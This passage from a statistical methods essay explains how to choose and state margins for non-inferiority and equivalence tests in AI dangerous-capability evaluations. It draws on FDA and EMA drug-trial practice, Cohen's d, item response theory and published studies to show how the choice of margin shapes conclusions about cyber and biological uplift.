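| GPT-5.3 Codex | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
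| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 6 of 10 |

If an evaluator used the average number of steps completed as a proxy for complete attacks, the slope relating the two would not be constant. An increase from 11 steps to 16 came with no complete attacks, while an increase from 16 to 22 came with several. A margin that is harmless for a weak model could therefore be too wide for a stronger one. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview completed the same number of steps on average, yet one finished three times as many attacks as the other. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance, which is another reason not to estimate a precise slope from these figures.

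Anterola and colleagues note that even a complete attack on a simulated network is only a proxy for success against a real company, whose staff may notice and respond. They describe all the parameter values in their cyber model as their own priors, which are informed guesses that future data should replace.

The margin is harder to derive in biology. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, which found that AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. The trial may have missed a real effect, and the two studies measured different tasks. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a large gain in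 written plans produces an equally large gain in the laboratory.

We can sometimes put an upper limit on the slope. Anterola and colleagues treat a biological attack as a chain of stages, from planning to delivery, and multiply the chances of getting through each one. Suppose would-be attackers already get through the planning stage 80% of the time. Help with planning could raise that to 100% at most, which would multiply the chance of overall success by 1.25. If only 5% get through the laboratory stage, help that raises this to 10% doubles the chance of overall success. In this example, a multiplier of 2 is therefore possible for a test of laboratory skill but not for a test of planning alone.

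The ceiling fails if a model that improves at planning also improves at other stages, because the factors multiply. It also fails if the model finds a way around a difficult stage. Anterola and colleagues warn that an attacker may have several routes to the same materials, and that automated laboratories are reducing the need for hands-on skill, which used to be a barrier.

The slope also depends on who is using the model. CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a particular harmful outcome. Better instructions may do little for a novice with no laboratory but could remove the last obstacle for a well-equipped group. A margin meant to cover both has to use the steeper slope.

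Anterola and colleagues concluded that they could not yet set a defensible numerical threshold for biological risk. They found no biological test that still had room for higher scores, had independent validation across companies, and covered the whole chain from planning to delivery. Until such a test exists, a margin for biology derived from tolerable harm will rest largely on expert guesses about the slope. The derivation is still worth publishing because readers can see those guesses and replace them.

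### A fraction of a known gap

Drug regulators set the margin in non-inferiority trials with a method that doesn't require estimating a slope. In these trials, a company compares its new drug with an existing one, often because giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

The FDA divides the choice of margin into two steps. M1 is the existing drug's whole effect over a placebo. If the new drug falls short of the existing one by less than M1, it still works better than a placebo. M2 is smaller, and is how much of that effect it would be acceptable for patients to lose. A statistics tutorial, *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, describes the same two-step reasoning in ICH E10, an international guideline on choosing control groups for clinical trials.

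The European Medicines Agency's draft guideline, which will replace its 2005 guideline on margins, gives an example in which earlier trials put the benefit of the existing drug over placebo between 10 and 16 units, with 95% confidence. The cautious value of M1 is therefore 10. With a margin of 4, the new drug would keep at least 6 of those 10 units, or 60% of the benefit.

For dangerous capabilities, the direction is reversed. Suppose the reference model scores 42% on a test and experts judge that a model scoring 62% would be dangerous. The 20-point gap corresponds to M1. If the developer allows a new model to use up at most a quarter of that gap, the margin is 5 points, which corresponds to M2.

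The reasons for trusting this calculation in medicine mostly don't apply to AI models. Drug companies measure M1 in trials that compare the existing drug with a placebo, but nobody has measured the score at which a model becomes dangerous, so the figure of 62% is a judgement. If the dangerous level were 52%, a quarter of the gap would be 2.5 points.

A measured gap is subject to sampling error. Suppose the 62% is the score of a group of experts on 200 items, and the reference model attempted a separate 200. The 95% confidence interval for the gap then runs from 10.4 to 29.6 points. Following the European example, the developer should use the bottom of that interval. A quarter of 10.4 is 2.6 points, just over half the margin the developer would get by ignoring sampling error.

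The drug method also relies on the constancy assumption, that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. An AI version would have to assume that a score of 62% still indicates the same risk as when the experts chose it. That may be false if attackers now have better tools to use alongside the model, and a model with a lower score could then be dangerous. The European Medicines Agency advises a stricter margin when a company expects the assumption to fail to some degree.

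The fraction also needs a reason. The agency does not accept a fraction of the old drug's effect alone as a clinical justification, because losing part of a very large effect could still harm patients. The same problem appears with AI if the reference model is weak. If it scores 2% and the dangerous level is 62%, a margin of a quarter of the gap is 15 points, but a rise from 2% to 17% might let people do something harmful that they could hardly do before.

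The method does have one advantage over a fixed margin when developers compare each release with the previous one, because its margin shrinks as models approach the dangerous level. With a fixed margin of 5 points, four releases could raise the score from 42% to the dangerous level of 62%. If each release may use only a quarter of the remaining gap, four releases could raise it from 42% to 47%, 50.8%, 53.6% and then 55.7%. True scores would never reach 62% as long as every release stayed within its margin. This protection still depends on having set the dangerous level correctly.

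EFSPI, a federation of statisticians in the European drug industry, argued in comments on an FDA draft that meeting M1 should be enough to show that a drug works, and that companies shouldn't have to meet M2 as well. The equivalent for AI would be to show that the new model scores below 62%. That would be useful, but it wouldn't show that the new model is no more capable than the reference model. If the new model's upper bound were 58%, a developer could reasonably say that it is below the dangerous level. But its score could still be 16 points higher than the reference model's.

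### Comparing the margin with gaps between groups

A margin is often easier to judge when compared with a difference people already understand. If novices solve 30% of a set of laboratory problems and experts solve 70%, a margin of 4 points is a tenth of the difference between them. Evaluators can also compare the margin with the gap between two generations of models, or express the margin in months of frontier progress or in standard deviations.

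But a tenth of a large gap can still matter. Suppose experts succeed at the real task five times as often as novices, and each point multiplies the chance of success by the same factor. A gain of 4 points multiplies that chance by about 1.17, which is more than the factor of 1.1 tolerated earlier. A margin of 2.4 points would keep the increase to a factor of 1.1.

This is the best use of a gap between groups, because it supplies the missing slope. The groups need to differ in real success by a known amount, and the difference in scores has to be the reason for it. The second condition rarely holds completely, because experts also have practical skill, equipment and colleagues. A model that raised a novice's score from 30% to 70% therefore probably wouldn't make that person five times as likely to succeed. The calculation then overestimates the slope and makes the margin too small, which at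 least errs on the side of caution.

The gap between novices' and experts' scores is less useful for setting a margin once models outscore both groups. Anterola and colleagues report that experts score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, while GPT-5.5 scores about 52%. The gap between novices and experts is little help in judging whether a further rise to 57% would matter.

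*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) used a gap between groups of models to set a margin. In the study, 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched references written by experts, on a scale from 0% (a perfect match) to 100% (no match). Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 47.0% and 49.4%, while the other eight models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%.

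Aledhari and colleagues tested whether those eight models were equivalent, using TOST with a margin of 5 points. They reasoned that the two groups of models were 30 to 48 points apart, depending on the subject, so a difference of 5 points would be about ten times smaller and too small to affect anyone's choice of model. All 28 pairs passed with this margin, and 24 passed with a margin of 3 points.

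Reporting more than one margin was a good decision, but the reason for choosing 5 points is weak. Five points is a sixth of 30, not a tenth. The study also reports a gap of only 19.2 points for questions on specialist knowledge, and 5 is more than a quarter of that. More importantly, the fact that two models are much better doesn't show that differences among the other eight are negligible. If it did, adding an even better model would have justified a wider margin for the same eight.

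The gap also came from the same ratings as the equivalence test. Aledhari and colleagues describe the margin as specified in advance, but they could not have known the size of the gap until they had the ratings. A margin based on an earlier study would have been more convincing.

It is also unclear which test Aledhari and colleagues ran. They say they used Welch's t-test, which treats two models' scores as unrelated even though both models answered the same questions. Recalculating that test from their published averages and effect sizes gives an upper bound of about 5.2 points for the difference between Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, so this pair should have failed at a margin of 5. A test that compared the two models question by question would give an upper bound of about 3.6, and the pair would pass. The published results fit that test much better. The supplement doesn't show which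 test they used, because the table introduced as showing the TOST results contains ordinary tests for a difference.

### Asking experts

When there are no data on the slope, evaluators can ask experts to estimate it. One established way is a Delphi study, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own.

It is better to ask experts how much a gain in score would help an attacker than to ask what margin they would choose. Choosing a margin also means deciding how much extra risk people should have to accept. A virologist may know more than most people about what would help an attacker, but has no special authority to make that decision, which is better left to a regulator or another body that answers to the public.

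Experts will disagree, so the evaluator also needs a rule for combining their answers. Suppose five experts say that a 10-point gain would multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.6 and 2. With a tolerated factor of 1.1, their answers give these margins:

| Rule | Margin |
|---|---|
| Calculate a margin for each expert and take the average | 4.5 points |
| Use the middle expert's multiplier | 3.6 points |
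| Keep the average predicted rise in success at 10% | 2.7 points |
| Use the most worried expert's multiplier | 1.4 points |

The third rule fits best if the aim is to limit expected harm and there is no reason to trust one expert more than another. Averaging the margins is the worst choice, because the 10-point margin from the expert who sees almost no danger pulls the average up. By the experts' own estimates, the averaged margin would allow an average rise in success of about 17%, well above the tolerated 10%. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the answers could more than triple the margin.

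Anterola and colleagues want biological panels to include specialists in biological weapons, people who work on defences, and people who can judge from test scores how much a model would really help an attacker. They acknowledge that any panel will have almost nothing to check its estimates against, because sophisticated modern biological attacks are so rare, whereas experts on computer attacks can use decades of incidents. Agreement among the biological experts may therefore show only that they share the same assumptions.

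Psychologists face a milder version of the problem. They call the smallest difference that would matter in theory or in practice the "smallest effect size of interest". A researcher might base it on whether patients notice a change, or on whether a benefit is worth its cost. If researchers have no better basis, Lakens also allows them to use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect.

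That last option is a poor way to set a safety margin, though it does reflect what a study can show. If both models truly solve 40% of items, an evaluation with 200 items each has 80% power for a margin of about 12 percentage points, and one with 50 items each has 80% power for a margin of about 24, so a developer that ran a smaller evaluation would get a larger margin. The European Medicines Agency rejects this approach. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the agency wants the company to admit that rather than invent a margin the trial can achieve.

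The agency's other advice on clinical margins adapts fairly well to AI. The agency tells companies to look for earlier trials in which people judged a difference of a certain size unimportant, and to consult experts or patients' representatives when there is little evidence. It also expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would consider important, because some differences are neither clearly important nor clearly negligible.

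The agency also doesn't accept a drug's other expected advantages, such as being easier to take, as a reason to widen the margin. An AI developer might similarly want to permit a larger gain in attack capability because the same model will help defenders. That benefit could be a good reason to release the model, but it doesn't make the gain in attack capability smaller, so the developer should report the gain first and weigh the benefit afterwards.

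### The objection that every margin is arbitrary

All these methods require somebody to choose at least one number, so a critic can call any margin arbitrary. Drug companies have made this complaint for years. EFSPI called the choice of M2 "subjective and probably in many cases not well-understood". According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the industry wanted a clearer definition than the FDA's 2010 draft provided, but the final version didn't supply one.

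The complaint is partly justified. In the 1990s, most trials submitted to the FDA that compared antibiotics used a sliding scale. If the better drug worked in 70% to 79% of patients, the new drug could be up to 20 percentage points worse. A 1997 European guideline proposed 10 points whatever the success rate. Both rules gave companies a definite margin, but the margin depended on the regulator.

But people who judge capability without stating a margin still use one implicitly. In the earlier example, two models solved 40% and 44% of 200 items each, and the upper bound on the difference was 12.1 points. Anyone who calls the new model "not meaningfully more capable" on the basis of that result has accepted a possible gain of 12 points. That margin is at least as arbitrary as 8, and readers can't question it because nobody wrote it down. If the developer states a margin of 8 and explains where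 it came from, a critic can argue that the slope is twice as steep, work out that the margin should be about 4, and check whether the claim still holds.

A stronger objection is that a derived margin can look more scientific than it is. The margin of 3.6 points is precise only because the example assumed values of exactly 1.1 and 1.3. Developers can guard against this by publishing their assumptions and reporting the verdict for several margins. If the upper bound is 1 point, the claim holds for every multiplier between 1.1 and 2, so the dispute about the slope doesn't affect the verdict. If the upper bound is 5 points, the claim holds only if the multiplier is near the bottom of that range.

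Anterola and colleagues tried to avoid a debatable number in their proposal for cyber risk. A model would trigger extra safeguards as soon as it completed the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. They argue that a line between none and some is harder to dispute than a line at, say, 5%. In practice, a single complete attack would trigger the rule, so the outcome depends heavily on how many attempts the model gets. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing all of 10 attempts, but less than a 1% chance of failing all of 100. At 95% confidence, ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above about 26%. Anterola and colleagues do require evaluators to fix the number of attempts in advance, but choosing that number also means choosing how capable a model can be without triggering the safeguards.

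## Margins stated in standard deviations

When evaluators can't work out how much harm a point on a test represents, they often state the margin in standard deviations instead. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing a difference by it gives a standardised effect size, and the most common one is Cohen's d:

d = (average with the new model − average with the baseline) / standard deviation

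If people with the new model average 53 points, people with the baseline average 50, and the standard deviation in both groups is 15, then d is 3/15, or 0.2. Because d has no unit, an evaluator can apply the same margin to a quiz marked out of 100 and a written plan rated from 1 to 5. But a margin of 0.2 is no easier to connect to harm than a margin of 3 points, and the number of points it represents can vary widely depending on which scores are used to calculate the standard deviation.

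### Where 0.2 and one half come from

In *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. He meant the labels for researchers who had to guess the size of an effect before they could decide how many people to recruit, not for deciding which effects are too small to matter. He warned that the labels were relative to the field and the research method, and recommended them only to people with no better basis for a guess.

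The other popular margin, half a standard deviation, comes from medicine. Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich (2003), in *Interpretation of changes in health-related quality of life*, reviewed 38 studies of the smallest change in a questionnaire score that matters to patients, and found that it was close to half a standard deviation in most of them. They limited their conclusion to chronic diseases and "most circumstances", and found larger values for acute conditions. A patient's ability to notice a change in their own health has no obvious bearing on how much extra help would matter to an attacker.

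Both conventions can permit a large increase in harm if only exceptional performers are dangerous. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and a person can carry out an attack only if they score at least two standard deviations above the baseline average. The table shows what happens if a new model raises everybody's score by the same amount.

| Gain in standard deviations | People above the dangerous score | Increase on the baseline |
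|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | None |
| 0.04 | 2.5% | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 6.7% | 2.9 times |

A "small" gain therefore increases the number of capable attackers by about 60%, and a gain of half a standard deviation nearly triples it. If a regulator tolerates an increase of only 10%, as in the earlier example, the margin has to be about 0.04 standard deviations, a fifth of Cohen's "small" effect.

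### The denominator decides the answer

An evaluation produces several kinds of spread. Items differ in whether the model solves them, participants differ in ability, and a model's overall score varies a little when evaluators run the same test again. Here is the same 3-point difference divided by each:

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation | d for a 3-point difference | Margin of 0.2 in points |
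|---|---|---|---|
| Single items, at a 50% pass rate | 50 points | 0.06 | 10 |
| Participants' scores | 15 points | 0.2 | 3 |
| Repeated runs of the whole test | 0.5 points | 6 | 0.1 |

The item-level figure is so large because each item scores either 0 or 100, which puts every score 50 points from the average. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations then allows a gain of almost 10 points. In the earlier example, a 10-point gain multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.3, but the regulator tolerated a factor of only 1.1.

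The item-level spread also depends on the pass rate. At 5% it is about 22 points, so a margin of 0.2 allows a gain of 4.4 points, which would nearly double the pass rate. (Cohen's h, a relative of d designed for proportions, adjusts for this change in spread.)

At the other extreme, d can be very large when it is calculated from a small run-to-run standard deviation. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) gave twelve models puzzles that required rearranging a list by swapping neighbouring elements. They compared models reasoning unaided with models that could call an exact solver, and ran each condition three times on the same puzzles. On the harder puzzles, GPT-4o solved 28.3% unaided and 89.7% with the solver. The standard deviations across runs were 1.8 and 1.2 points, so d is about 40.

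Guo and colleagues report a d above 30 for every model (though their published averages give about 29 for o3-mini), and they warn against reading it as a conventional effect size. They had set the models to pick the most likely next word every time, so the three runs should have been nearly identical. The remaining variation came from technical details such as how servers group requests, and it is a poor guide to how results would vary on other puzzles. Dividing GPT-4o's 61-point gain by the standard deviation across individual puzzles gives a d of about 1.6, which is still very large but is one twenty-fifth of the figure based on variation between runs.

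In the same experiment, the choice of standard deviation could reverse a claim of equivalence. Encouraging GPT-4o to reason for longer raised its accuracy from 28.3% to 29.1%. The run-level d for this gain is about 0.46, nearly "medium" by Cohen's labels, while the item-level d is about 0.02. Guo and colleagues used a margin of 5 percentage points, and TOST supported equivalence, although they call the result suggestive because it rests on three runs. A margin of 0.2 run-level standard deviations would have been about 0.35 points, which is smaller than the observed gain of 0.8 points.

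Run-to-run spread, like other measurement error, usually shrinks when evaluators add items, so a margin based on it would be wider for a noisier evaluation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends a margin tied to an energy budget or "a known noise floor" over a round number. A noise floor may be reasonable for comparing the speed of two programs, but for a dangerous capability it has the same defect, because a noisier evaluation would get a wider margin.

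### A 3-point margin for translations

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, used Cohen's 0.2 to defend a margin of 3 points on a 0–100 scale. They tested whether raters penalise a document stitched together from several systems' translations, with abrupt changes of style and terminology. Ten professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations one passage at a time. The stitched documents scored 1.00 point higher than coherent ones (90% interval −0.04 to 2.05), and TOST supported equivalence.

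Kim and colleagues justified their 3-point margin on the grounds that it is about 0.2 standard deviations of the observed scores, which had a standard deviation of 13 to 15 points, and that it is smaller than the usual disagreement between raters. The second reason is mistaken because raters disagree about individual scores, while the margin applies to averages. Two raters may differ by 10 points on one passage, but much of that disagreement cancels out when scores are averaged over hundreds of passages, so a 3-point gap between averages can still be real and important.

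The argument from the standard deviation is also weak, because that spread combines differences between passages, raters and translation systems. The gaps between systems are a more useful guide. On coherent documents, the nine systems' averages ranged from 77.9 to 92.0, so a margin of 3 points is about a fifth of that range. A human translator's work averaged 91.8 and GPT-4.1's averaged 89.2, a gap of 2.6 points, which falls within the margin. Somebody asking whether GPT-4.1 translates as well as a human would probably want a narrower one.

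Kim and colleagues also reported results for margins of 5 and 7 points, but any comparison that passes at 3 also passes at 5 and 7. A stricter margin would have been more informative. The main comparison would have narrowly failed at 2 points, because its interval reaches 2.05.

The study also shows that similar scores don't guarantee similar documents. In a separate check, readers saw two versions of a passage and chose the one that seemed to be the work of a single translator. They chose correctly in 87.3% of trials, yet the scoring method barely detected the difference. Kim and colleagues attributed this to the scoring method rather than the raters. Choosing a different denominator for d could not have revealed the problem, because every version of d is calculated from the same scores.

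### A quarter of a point for audio

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) uses the half-deviation rule. Stylianou and colleagues trained a small model to adjust a loudspeaker's sound in response to plain-language requests, and compared it with GPT-4o mini. Eleven listeners rated from 1 to 5 how well each model carried out 30 requests. The small model averaged 3.04 and GPT-4o mini 2.92. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.095), so the researchers rightly then ran TOST.

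Their margin was 0.25 points. They put the standard deviation of the ratings at about 0.88, which makes half a standard deviation 0.44, and they described 0.25 as the more conservative choice. The estimated difference was 0.115 points with a standard error of 0.069:

90% interval = 0.115 ± 1.645 × 0.069 = 0.002 to 0.229

The whole interval lies above zero, which is some evidence that the small model is slightly better. It also lies within the margin, so the models count as equivalent. The ordinary test was not significant because it corresponds to the wider 95% interval, which runs from −0.020 to 0.250 and includes zero. The top of that interval reaches the margin, so the result would not pass the stricter standard that drug regulators use.

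Here too, the margin given by the half-deviation rule depends on which standard deviation is used. The figure of 0.88 matches the spread that remains after the statistical model removes differences between listeners and between requests, and would give a margin of 0.44. Including those differences raises the standard deviation to about 1.15, which would give a margin of 0.57.

A margin of 0.25 is stricter than either, but a margin can be stricter than a loose rule and still be too large. A model would gain 0.25 points on average if one response in four earned an extra point, and 0.44 if nearly half of them did. A listener or a manufacturer can judge whether a difference described this way matters, which they can't do from the standard deviation. The analysis also accounts for some listeners being harsher than others but not for differences in which model they prefer, so with only eleven listeners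 the interval may be too narrow.

### How a mixed group of participants widens the margin

Both studies stated the margin in points and used the standard deviation only to justify it. If an evaluator instead states the margin as "0.2 standard deviations", its size in points depends on which participants are chosen.

Suppose novices average 30 points on a test of laboratory planning and experts average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. A new model raises everyone's score by 4 points.

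| Participants | Standard deviation | Margin of 0.2 in points | d for a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices only | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| 90% novices, 10% experts | 15.6 | 3.1 | 0.26 |
| Half novices, half experts | 22.4 | 4.5 | 0.18 |

The gain is twice the margin among novices alone but falls within the margin in the evenly mixed group, even though each novice gets the same help in both. Whether a large enough trial supports the claim therefore depends on whom the developer recruited. A developer could get the favorable result without intending to, since recruiting a broad range of people usually seems like good practice.

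Careless marking has a similar effect. If inconsistent graders add random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points to the novices' scores, the total standard deviation rises from 10 points to 14.1, and the margin rises from 2 points to 2.8. A margin fixed in points would stay at 2, so the extra noise would only make the claim harder to prove.

Standardised margins are still useful to evaluators, who can calculate how many people to recruit without knowing anything about the test. If the new model adds nothing, a trial with two separate groups needs about 310 people in each for an 80% chance of confirming a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, but only about 50 in each for a margin of 0.5. The smaller sample makes 0.5 standard deviations tempting for a reason unrelated to harm.

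### The standard deviation is itself an estimate

Even with a well-chosen group, the evaluator has to estimate the standard deviation, usually from the same participants whose scores are being tested. *Conditional Equivalence Testing* (2017) gives half the estimated standard deviation as an example of a margin for cases with no accepted standard. The evaluator can fix that formula in advance, but the margin's size in points depends on the estimate.

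Suppose the true standard deviation is 15 points and the evaluator estimates it from 20 people. If scores follow a bell curve, 95% of such samples will give an estimate between about 10.3 and 19.7. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations could then be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.9 points, depending on who took part.

Lakens's primer on equivalence tests had suggested that researchers could convert a standardised margin into points with the observed standard deviation and then run TOST as usual. Campbell (2020), in *Equivalence testing for standardized effect sizes in linear regression*, showed why this is wrong. A hypothesis has to be about the true state of affairs, not about the sample the researcher happened to draw. With a margin of one half, the two versions of the null hypothesis against an increase are:

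- Invalid: the true difference is at least 0.5 × the standard deviation observed in the sample.
- Valid: the true difference divided by the true standard deviation is at least 0.5.

The valid version treats d itself as the unknown quantity. Its test must allow for error in the standard deviation as well as in the difference, so it uses the non-central t-distribution. This distribution describes how the ratio of an observed difference to its standard error varies when the true difference is some size other than zero, such as the margin, whereas the ordinary t-distribution assumes a true difference of zero.

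For two separate groups of n people each, a non-superiority test with a margin of 0.5 works like this:

1. Multiply the observed d by √(n/2) to get the test statistic, t.
2. Multiply the margin by √(n/2) to get the non-centrality, which is roughly where t would fall if the true d equalled the margin. With 50 people per group, it is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5.
3. Find the value that t would fall below only 5% of the time if the true d equalled the margin. Here it is about 0.85.
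4. Accept the claim if t is below that value, which here means an observed d below about 0.17.

The uncorrected test gives almost the same cut-off in this example, and Campbell acknowledges that the difference is often small in practice. His simulations suggest that the uncorrected test passes too many false claims of equivalence when samples are large and loses a little power when they are small. For large separate groups and a margin of 0.5 standard deviations, an approximate calculation gives a false-pass rate of 5.3% instead of 5%.

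The error can be more serious when each person tries both models. Pairing the scores makes the estimate of the difference much more precise but barely improves the estimate of the standard deviation, which the uncorrected test treats as exact. If the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.9, the same calculation gives a false-pass rate of about 9%. These trials should use a corrected test designed for paired data, or a margin stated in points.

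Campbell extends the method to regression, which analysts use to adjust for differences such as participants' experience. Regression software often reports a standardised coefficient, which is easy to confuse with d. When half the participants have the new model and half have the baseline, the coefficient is roughly half of d. An analyst who used Cohen's 0.2 as the margin for the coefficient would therefore allow a d of about 0.4.

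A mixed group can still widen the margin after any of these corrections. The corrections give the test the right error rate for a claim about d, but an evaluator still has to explain why that d would be harmless among those participants.

### When standardising is defensible

Campbell recommends scales with well-understood units wherever possible, and regards standardised margins as an option for scales that are hard to interpret. Dividing by a standard deviation doesn't show how much a one-point difference on such a scale matters, but it can express different scales in a common unit. That is a good reason to use it when an evaluator combines results from several instruments.

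In the translation study, Kim and colleagues tested fourteen automatic scoring methods alongside the human raters. They set each margin according to the method's scale, using, for example, 3 points on scales of 100 and 0.05 on scales from 0 to 1. Relative to the differences between systems, some of these margins were much looser than others. On chrF, which measures overlap with a reference translation, the nine systems scored from 23.4 to 33.2, so 3 points was about a third of the gap between best and worst. On CometKiwi, a trained scoring model, they scored from 0.806 to 0.861, so 0.05 was about nine tenths of the gap. The intervals were narrow enough that both methods would have passed much stricter margins, but setting each margin at the same fraction of the spread between systems would have made the margins similarly strict on every scale.

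An evaluator who pools several trials should calculate the standard deviation for each instrument from comparable groups of people. If one trial tests only novices and another tests both novices and experts, the same 4-point gain gives a d of 0.40 in the first and 0.18 in the second, as in the table above. Averaging those two values would mix differences in recruitment with differences in uplift.

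The other defensible use is to take the standard deviation from an outside reference group before the trial begins. A developer might give the test to 500 biology graduates who have only the internet, find a standard deviation of 15 points, and set a margin of 0.2 × 15 = 3 points for every later trial. Because this margin is fixed, the ordinary non-superiority test is valid, and a broader mix of participants or noisier marking can't widen the margin. The figure of 15 is still an estimate, but an error in it affects the justification for the margin, not the error rate of the non-superiority test.

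The developer also has to justify choosing 0.2 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, limiting the rise in capable attackers to 10% would require a margin of about 0.6 points instead of 3.

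## Pass rates and scores that have no natural unit

A margin fixed in percentage points avoids the trouble with standard deviations, but how much capability a percentage point represents depends on the items in the test. Suppose a test has 100 items. Two models both solve 40 easy items every time and never solve 40 very hard ones. Of the other 20, the baseline model solves 5 and the new model solves 15, so the scores are 45% and 55%, a gain of 10 points. With the same two models, removing the 80 items on which they never differ changes the scores to 25% and 75%, a gain of 50 points. Keeping those items and adding another 100 easy ones shrinks the gain to 5 points, which is within a margin of 8 points.

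A margin in points therefore applies only to one set of items, and an evaluator who changes the items has to work it out again. Otherwise a developer could bring a gain below the margin by padding the test.

The size of a change in pass rate also depends on how difficult the items are. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* argues that a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or where it fails, and points to item response theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the test. The theory works with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a pass rate of 80% means odds of 4. In the simplest version, the logarithm of the odds equals the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. Adding 1 to a model's ability then multiplies its odds by about 2.7 on every item. This same improvement raises the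 pass rate by 23 points on a middling item (from 50% to 73%), 1.7 points on a hard one (from 1% to 2.7%) and 0.6 points on an easy one (from 99% to 99.6%).

Real benchmarks differ just as much. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists scores for GPT-4o (the November 2024 version) and GPT-5 mini on two sets of maths problems. On OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a school competition, GPT-4o scored 6% and GPT-5 mini scored 78%. On FrontierMath, which is much harder, they scored 0% and 19%. With a margin of 20 points on FrontierMath, an evaluator could have called the two models equally capable.

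### Four ways to state a margin

Write p for the baseline's pass rate and q for the new model's. Evaluators can compare them in at least four ways:

- Difference: q − p
- Ratio: q / p
- Odds ratio: [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]
- Arcsine difference, or Cohen's h: 2 arcsin √q − 2 arcsin √p

The arcsine of a number is the angle, here in radians, whose sine is that number. The formula stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where pass rates vary less by chance, so a given h is about equally hard to detect at any baseline.

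The table gives the highest pass rate that each kind of margin allows. All four margins allow a rise from a baseline of 10% to about 15%.

| Margin | Baseline 1% | Baseline 10% | Baseline 50% | Baseline 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of 5 points | 6% | 15% | 55% | 95% |
| Ratio of 1.5 | 1.5% | 15% | 75% | 135%, so no limit |
| Odds ratio of 1.5 | 1.5% | 14.3% | 60% | 93.1% |
| Arcsine difference of 0.15 | 3.0% | 14.9% | 57.5% | 94.0% |

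Away from 10%, they come apart. The 5-point margin lets a model succeed six times as often as a baseline of 1%, while the ratio and the odds ratio allow only half as many successes again. At a baseline of 50%, the 5-point margin is the strictest of the four. At 90%, the ratio margin is meaningless, because even a perfect model would pass. (A ratio of 1.5 stops limiting anything once the baseline reaches two thirds.)

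The odds ratio for a 5-point rise depends on the baseline. It is about 6.3 at a baseline of 1%, 1.6 at 10%, 1.2 at 50% and 2.1 at 90%.

Cohen gave h the same labels as d, so 0.2 counts as "small". An increase of that size raises a 50% pass rate to about 60%, but it raises a 1% pass rate to about 4%, which is about four times as many successful attacks.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. In the study mentioned earlier, non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol that people with only the internet had. If 2% of the internet-only group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean 8.8% of the AI group did, which is 4.4 times the rate. If 20% had succeeded, it would mean 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate.

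### Matching the scale to the threat

A difference suits a threat where the number of attempts is roughly fixed and every success does the same harm. If criminals send scam messages to 1,000 people, a 5-point rise in the success rate adds 50 victims, whether the rise is from 1% to 6% or from 50% to 55%. Quartagno, Walker and colleagues (2020) make the same point about patients in *Handling an uncertain control group event risk in non-inferiority trials*. A rise in treatment failures from 5% to 10% harms as many people as a rise from 45% to 50%, though they note that many investigators would consider the first more important.

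A ratio makes sense when the limit on harm is also a ratio, such as the tolerated factor of 1.1 used earlier. It is usually better for rare and catastrophic attacks, where an increase of 5 points could be several times the existing risk. But if the baseline model never succeeds in the evaluation, the ratio can't be calculated, and the verdict depends on how many attempts the baseline model had.

The ratio also suits an attack made up of many steps, because gains on each step multiply. Suppose an attack has ten independent steps and the baseline model completes each one 90% of the time, so it completes the whole attack about 35% of the time. If the chance of a complete attack may rise by a factor of 1.1, the success rate on each step may rise by a factor of only about 1.01, from 90% to 90.9%. A margin of 5 percentage points per step would let the chance of a complete attack rise from 35% to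 60%.

An odds ratio is the natural scale when a failed attempt gets the attacker caught. If attempts are independent, the average number of successes before the first failure equals the odds of success. An attacker who succeeds 90% of the time averages 9 successes before being caught, and one who succeeds 95% of the time averages 19. The pass rate rises by only 5 points, or a factor of 1.06, but the harm more than doubles. An odds ratio also makes sense when the test is only a proxy for underlying ability, because under item response theory a fixed gain in ability multiplies the odds by the same amount on easy and hard items.

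The arcsine difference doesn't correspond to any obvious threat. Its advantages are statistical, and they matter mainly when the evaluator can't predict the baseline.

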